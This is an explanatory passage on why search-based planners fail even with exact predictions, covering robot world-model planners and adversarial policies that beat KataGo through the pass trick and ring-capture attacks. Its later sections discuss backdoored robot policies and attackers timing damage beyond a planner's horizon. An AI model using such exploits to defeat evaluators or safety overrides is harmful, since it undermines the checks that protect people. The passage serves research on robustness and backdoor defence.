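A planner can also fail when every prediction is correct. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) shows this on 16 Meta-World tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. The planner chose every action in this test, with no learned policy to correct.

The researchers replaced the world model with the simulator in which the robot was acting. Before each decision, the program saved the simulator's complete state. It ran one candidate plan for five steps, recorded the score, restored the saved state, and ran the next candidate. After the search, it restored the state again and executed the first step of the chosen plan. The researchers replayed actions from saved states to check that the restored simulator behaved identically. The planner therefore had exact predictions of what every candidate would do over the next five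 steps.

The score measured how close a candidate came to a target $g$, a state taken from an expert's demonstration:

$$J(a) = \min_{1 \le k \le 5} \lVert s_k(a) - g \rVert$$

where $s_k(a)$ lists the positions of the hand and the object and the opening of the gripper after $k$ steps. The target moved forward along the demonstration as the robot progressed. Alrasheed and colleagues placed it either five or 20 steps ahead and left the rollout at five steps.

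| Target | Success with the exact simulator | Success with a learned world model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps ahead | 92% | 76% |
| 20 steps ahead | 41% | 40% |

With a nearby target, the exact simulator did 16 points better than the learned planner. Prediction errors probably cause some of this gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the learned planner measured distance in its compressed representation of the images instead of using positions. With the distant target, the exact simulator had practically no advantage. Moving the target closer turned 165 of the exact simulator's failures into successes and caused no new failures.

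Distance to a target poorly measures progress when the robot has to make a detour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gripper is 30 cm from a target 20 steps ahead and has to go around a handle to reach it. One candidate moves straight towards the target and is 22 cm away after five steps, but the handle then blocks it. Another goes around the handle and would reach the target on step 20, but it never gets closer than 30 cm in the first five steps. A planner that compares distances over those five steps picks the first candidate, even though the simulator predicts both movements perfectly.

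A test with a learned model found a similar reversal. In a drawer-closing task, the planner compared an expert's next actions with 100 random sequences, using a target 20 steps ahead. About 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert with a five-step rollout, but none did with a 20-step rollout. More often, the distant target made the scores almost equal. On one task, the relative gap between the best candidate and the average fell from 0.40 with a target five steps ahead to 0.03 with one 20 steps ahead. When true scores are this close, a small prediction error can change their ranking.

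### Longer rollouts or a better score

Alrasheed and colleagues then lengthened the rollouts to reach the target. They used eight of the 16 tasks, with targets 20 steps ahead.

| Rollout | Candidates per round | Success, exact simulator | Success, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 100 | 3.8% | 16.9% |
| 20 steps | 25 | 46.3% | 29.4% |
| 20 steps | 100 | 55.0% | 36.9% |

The first two settings simulate the same number of steps, so the improvement doesn't depend on extra computation. The learned model gained only 29% to 39% as much as the exact simulator. Errors that build up over 20 predicted steps may explain part of this gap, although the two planners again measured distance differently. In the five-step row, the exact simulator did worse than the learned model. Its predictions were perfect, so the reason must lie in how it measured distance or picked targets.

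Longer rollouts also helped when the planner had only a picture of the finished task. Across all 16 tasks, imagining 30 steps instead of five raised the learned planner's success from 30% to 47% with the same amount of simulation. A prediction network 81 times larger didn't help; it predicted more accurately but couldn't rank actions for more distant targets. On three tasks where the planner had always failed, ten times as many candidates still produced no successes in 60 attempts.

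*IMWM* (2026) describes another planner that barely improved when given the true dynamics, but for a different reason. Its search often failed to find a good plan. So even with exact prediction, the search may never try the right action, or the right action may be scored below a worse one.

Even an exact simulator can't help when the important consequence comes after the rollout ends and the score doesn't represent it. Plan2Cleanse has this problem because its robot rollouts in a physics engine last only five steps and it uses no value estimate.

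Crosby's planner looks only ten steps ahead in attempts that can last 300, but its value function learned from recordings of complete attempts. If the robot reaches for the wrong drawer, the recordings can show that similar states usually ended in failure, even if much later. That may be why replacing the value function hurt performance more than any other change. The planner also depends on those recordings, so an imagined state unlike any of them may get a meaningless value. Nobody has yet combined this value function with an exact simulator. Doing so would show how many of the remaining failures come from the world model.

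Alrasheed and colleagues also used a learned model to choose among actions proposed by a policy, which is closer to an override. At every step, the VLA policy π0 proposed eight action sequences, and the planner chose the one predicted to come closest to a target five steps ahead. Success rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks with the most room for improvement, the learned model produced 82% of the gain achieved with the exact simulator. On four tasks with new objects or movements, success was 2.5% without the planner and 6.2% with it, because the policy rarely proposed a good action. The targets came from an expert's run of the same attempt, which an operator would not normally have.

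### Imagined futures with the same random draws

Some world models start each prediction from random noise, so even two rollouts of the same actions can differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, remove this difference with common random numbers. A frozen policy proposes three action sequences, and the world model predicts the future of each from the same noise, so the futures differ mainly because the actions do. The system executes the sequence whose future is closest to the average, stops at the step where the futures start to diverge faster (after 4 to 10 actions), and replans. On 24 simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of π0.5 from 88.1% to 93.5%. Most of the benefit came from choosing when to stop, which alone reached 91.3%, whereas choosing the sequence closest to the average alone reached only 86.3%. Executing eight actions every time gave 92.9%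 in a smaller test. Li and colleagues don't isolate the effect of sharing the noise in this comparison.

Predicted futures can agree and still be bad. If a policy proposes three versions of the same mistake, their predicted futures may agree closely, and the program will execute more of the mistake before taking a new observation. The method therefore suits a policy whose proposals are mostly sound and would be a poor defence against a backdoor.

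### Tests on real robots

Most of these results come from simulated robots, even where the planner had no access to the simulator. Crosby and colleagues also tested their override on a real Franka arm that had to open a lunchbox with a soft cloth lid. The policy was a smaller network trained on 105 demonstrations, all from one starting position. From other starting positions, it succeeded in 40% of 120 attempts without the override and 60% of 50 attempts with it. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

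The gate stayed shut in 16 of the 50 attempts, all of which succeeded. It opened in the other 34, of which 14 succeeded. At the policy's own success rate, about 20 of the 50 attempts would have succeeded without the planner. If those 20 include the 16 attempts in which the gate stayed shut, the planner added about ten successes. All 20 failures happened after the gate had opened, so better detection would not have prevented them.

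Each search produced four actions and added 0.108 seconds to the 0.18 seconds that the policy needed for one query. The robot could therefore keep moving during an intervention, at about 14 actions per second. It still completed 20% fewer steps within the 30-second limit than without the override.

Li and colleagues tried their method on a real AgiBot G2 robot, which had to separate blocks and sort parcels. Success rose from 67% to 72% with 100 attempts per method, a difference that could easily be chance. The programs by Liu and colleagues ran on two real assembly and packing tasks, but a person made the corrections. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* draws its real-robot evidence from 2,958 recorded episodes. As in simulation, its world models got worse at picking out the recorded actions as the target moved further away, but they never controlled a real robot.

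None of these tests measured safety. Crosby and colleagues say that their method monitors task completion, whereas a safety filter prevents the robot from entering forbidden states. Their planner doesn't check that the states it chooses are recoverable, meaning that a backup controller could safely stop the robot from them. They also adapted LatentSafe to pursue task completion, so their comparison doesn't show that it is a poor safety filter.

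The labels on the recordings also limit what the value function can learn about harm. An attempt that runs out of time and one that breaks a bottle both count as failures. If the arm hits something on the way but still opens the drawer, the attempt counts as a success, and the value function learns to favour the states that led to it. An operator could label such attempts as failures, but the planner would still weigh collisions against task progress instead of ruling them out.

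## Go programs: search with exact rules and a flawed evaluator

Crosby's planner scores imagined states with a value function trained on recordings of the policy it corrects, so its scores can be wrong for states missing from those recordings. Go is a good setting for studying this problem because Go programs search with the exact rules of the game, so their mistakes can't come from the simulator.

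In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board that usually has 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, plays far better than any human in normal games. But it lost most of its games against a program that amateurs can beat, even when it examined ten million positions before each move.

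### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo has a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being good, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Both are outputs of one neural network. KataGo's search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and each addition is called a visit.

1. The search starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing one move at each position.
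2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position and stops.
3. The value network scores the new position. If the game is over, the rules supply the result instead.
4. The score enters the average of every earlier position on the path.

When it is KataGo's turn at position $x$, the search follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

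Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average score of $c$ and everything examined below it, $\pi(c)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, and $S$ counts the positions examined from a given point onwards. The first term favours moves that have scored well. The second favours moves that the search has rarely tried and to which the policy network gives a high probability. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and takes the lowest total. After the last visit, KataGo usually plays the move that received the most visits.

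KataGo makes a relative comparison without a gate, since it searches before every move. It also has no tail policy, because the value network evaluates the position where each simulated line of moves stops.

Both networks are trained on games that KataGo plays against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by KataGo's developer David Wu, explains that the value network is trained to predict who won those games, and the policy network to imitate the search's choices. Both networks can therefore be wrong about situations that rarely come up in self-play.

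### Two ways to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to find such situations. (This is not the team that wrote *BACKDOORL*.) Each adversary was a small network that started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but couldn't see its weights. It trained first against weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

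The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, then passed too, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247, though its value network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning after its last move.

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hard-coded rule against passing too early and trained a second adversary. This adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move that even a player with a few months' experience might find. But its predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

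The adversary loses to amateurs, so it doesn't win by playing well in general. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server.

### Win rates at each search budget

The second adversary used 600 visits per move in all these games, against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
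|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With the passing rule in place, the adversary won 100% of games against KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 visits or more. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

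Search clearly helped, but using about 2,400 times as much lowered the adversary's win rate by only 25 percentage points. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The largest searches ran on many parallel threads, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker for the same number of visits and so raises the adversary's win rate. But the adversary's planning assumed that KataGo doesn't search, so its predictions probably got worse as KataGo searched more, which would lower its win rate.

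To avoid the second problem, the expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each at KataGo's last chance to win. When KataGo searched these positions again, it preferred a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. This is good evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement as well as making it harder to predict.

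Five other positions came from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Search has to reach a position that reveals the loss

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a search with exact rules can still choose the wrong move. Suppose KataGo's ring is in danger, and it is comparing two moves. Rescuing the ring gives up some territory but wins 90% of the time, which the value network correctly estimates. Playing elsewhere lets the adversary capture the ring eight moves later, after which KataGo wins only 2% of the time. If KataGo plays elsewhere, the value network gives 0.99 to every position before the capture and 0.02 to every position after it.

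The score for playing elsewhere is an average, so it depends on how many of the positions examined lie beyond the capture.

| Share of positions beyond the capture | Score for playing elsewhere | Score for rescuing the ring | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.90 | Playing elsewhere |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.90 | Playing elsewhere |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | Rescuing the ring |

The ranking changes once about 9% of the positions lie beyond the capture. Until then, more visits mostly add positions with the same wrong score. Comparing the two moves doesn't cancel the error, because the value network overrates only one of them, by 0.97, which is more than the true gap of 0.88. A value network that accounted for the danger would rank the moves correctly after a single visit to each.

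The policy network can make this worse because it also guides the search through the opponent's replies. If it gives the capturing moves a low probability, the search will seldom try them. This probably explains why, in one position where the capture was only three moves away, KataGo still chose wrongly with a million visits and needed 2.5 million to find the right move. With 200 legal moves at each turn, there are 8 million three-move sequences, so a million visits can miss the important one if the policy network gives its moves a low probability.

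An adversary can also learn to set deeper traps. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, an earlier version of the adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after the decisive mistake. In games that the final version won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. If a search considered five plausible moves at every turn, two extra moves would multiply the number of sequences by 25.

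The passing trick worked much less well against search. When KataGo used eight visits, the first adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 visits the trick stopped working. The value network was just as wrong about these positions, but two passes end the game, and the rules then give the true result. A search that looks two moves ahead can therefore discover the loss without relying on the value network. (The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this adversary had trained only against KataGo without search. A version that modelled KataGo's search correctly won 88% of games at eight visits, but only 8% at 16.)

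### Repairing the networks

If search can't reach the loss, the alternative is to improve the networks. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions that contained these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated network with 32 visits. But after further training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

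In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo and training its adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries or adapted old ones to attack each program. All the win rates in this table come from variants of the ring attack.

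| Defended program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The rows are for different adversaries, so they don't show that KataGo got worse between December and May. The adversary trained against the May version also did better against the December version, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer had far less training than KataGo and plays worse at the same number of visits, but its result still suggests that convolution isn't the cause of the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent that reasons the same way it does.

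Training worked against attacks that the network had already seen. After the developers added examples of the attack on the December version to the training data, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But networks did not generalise from one kind of ring to another, even though humans find the variants about equally easy to defend against.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether more search time lets a program correct its own mistakes. They compared how quickly extra search helped it against an adversary and against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. The program needed more search to counter the strongest ring attacks than to beat its copy.

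Extra search helped KataGo much more against two other attacks. In one, KataGo gives away two stones that it could win back only by repeating an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much less effective against larger searches. In the other, an unusual ring attack, KataGo fills the last empty point next to its own stones, so the adversary can capture them on the next move. The adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096 visits.

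Both mistakes have consequences within a few moves, which may be why search corrects them. Another possible reason is that neither adversary trained against very large searches. But the adversary that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits had trained against no more than 1,024 visits.

These percentages describe networks from 2022 to 2024, not current Go programs. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger network that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024. The published version of their paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), still concludes that none of the three defences withstands an adversary that adapts to it.

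*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This design reduced the mean squared error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07, and an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. These results fit the explanation that the ring attack depends on how the network judges rings.

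### How far the Go results apply to robots

The Go results are most relevant to planners that use a learned value estimate, such as DMPS, LOOP and Crosby's. Plan2Cleanse has no value network to distort its planning, although its tail policy may already be triggered.

Rewards also arrive sooner in control than in Go. A Go player learns the result only when the game ends, so a search that stops earlier has to rely on the value network. A walking robot gets a reward at every step, and if it falls within five steps, an exact simulator will show the fall. The Go results are therefore a poor guide to failures that happen quickly, and more relevant to slow ones, such as a robot gradually getting into a position it can't recover from.

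Go has a finite list of legal moves and no physics to predict, whereas a robot's planner has to sample from continuous torques and usually relies on an approximate simulator. KataGo also has far more time than a robot, which has milliseconds for each decision. Its largest search in these games examined ten million positions per move, 4,000 times as many as the 2,500 simulated steps in a Plan2Cleanse override for a humanoid. A robot can't search that much to compensate for a bad evaluator.

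Nobody planted KataGo's flaw. It probably came from self-play, which trained both the policy and value networks, so it is not surprising that they share it. An operator facing a planted backdoor might avoid a shared flaw by training the evaluator separately, on data the attacker couldn't influence. But an attacker who knew the planner's horizon could still design a backdoor whose damage appears only beyond it, much as the Go adversary seems to have learned to set deeper traps. Chen and colleagues did not test Plan2Cleanse against such an attacker.
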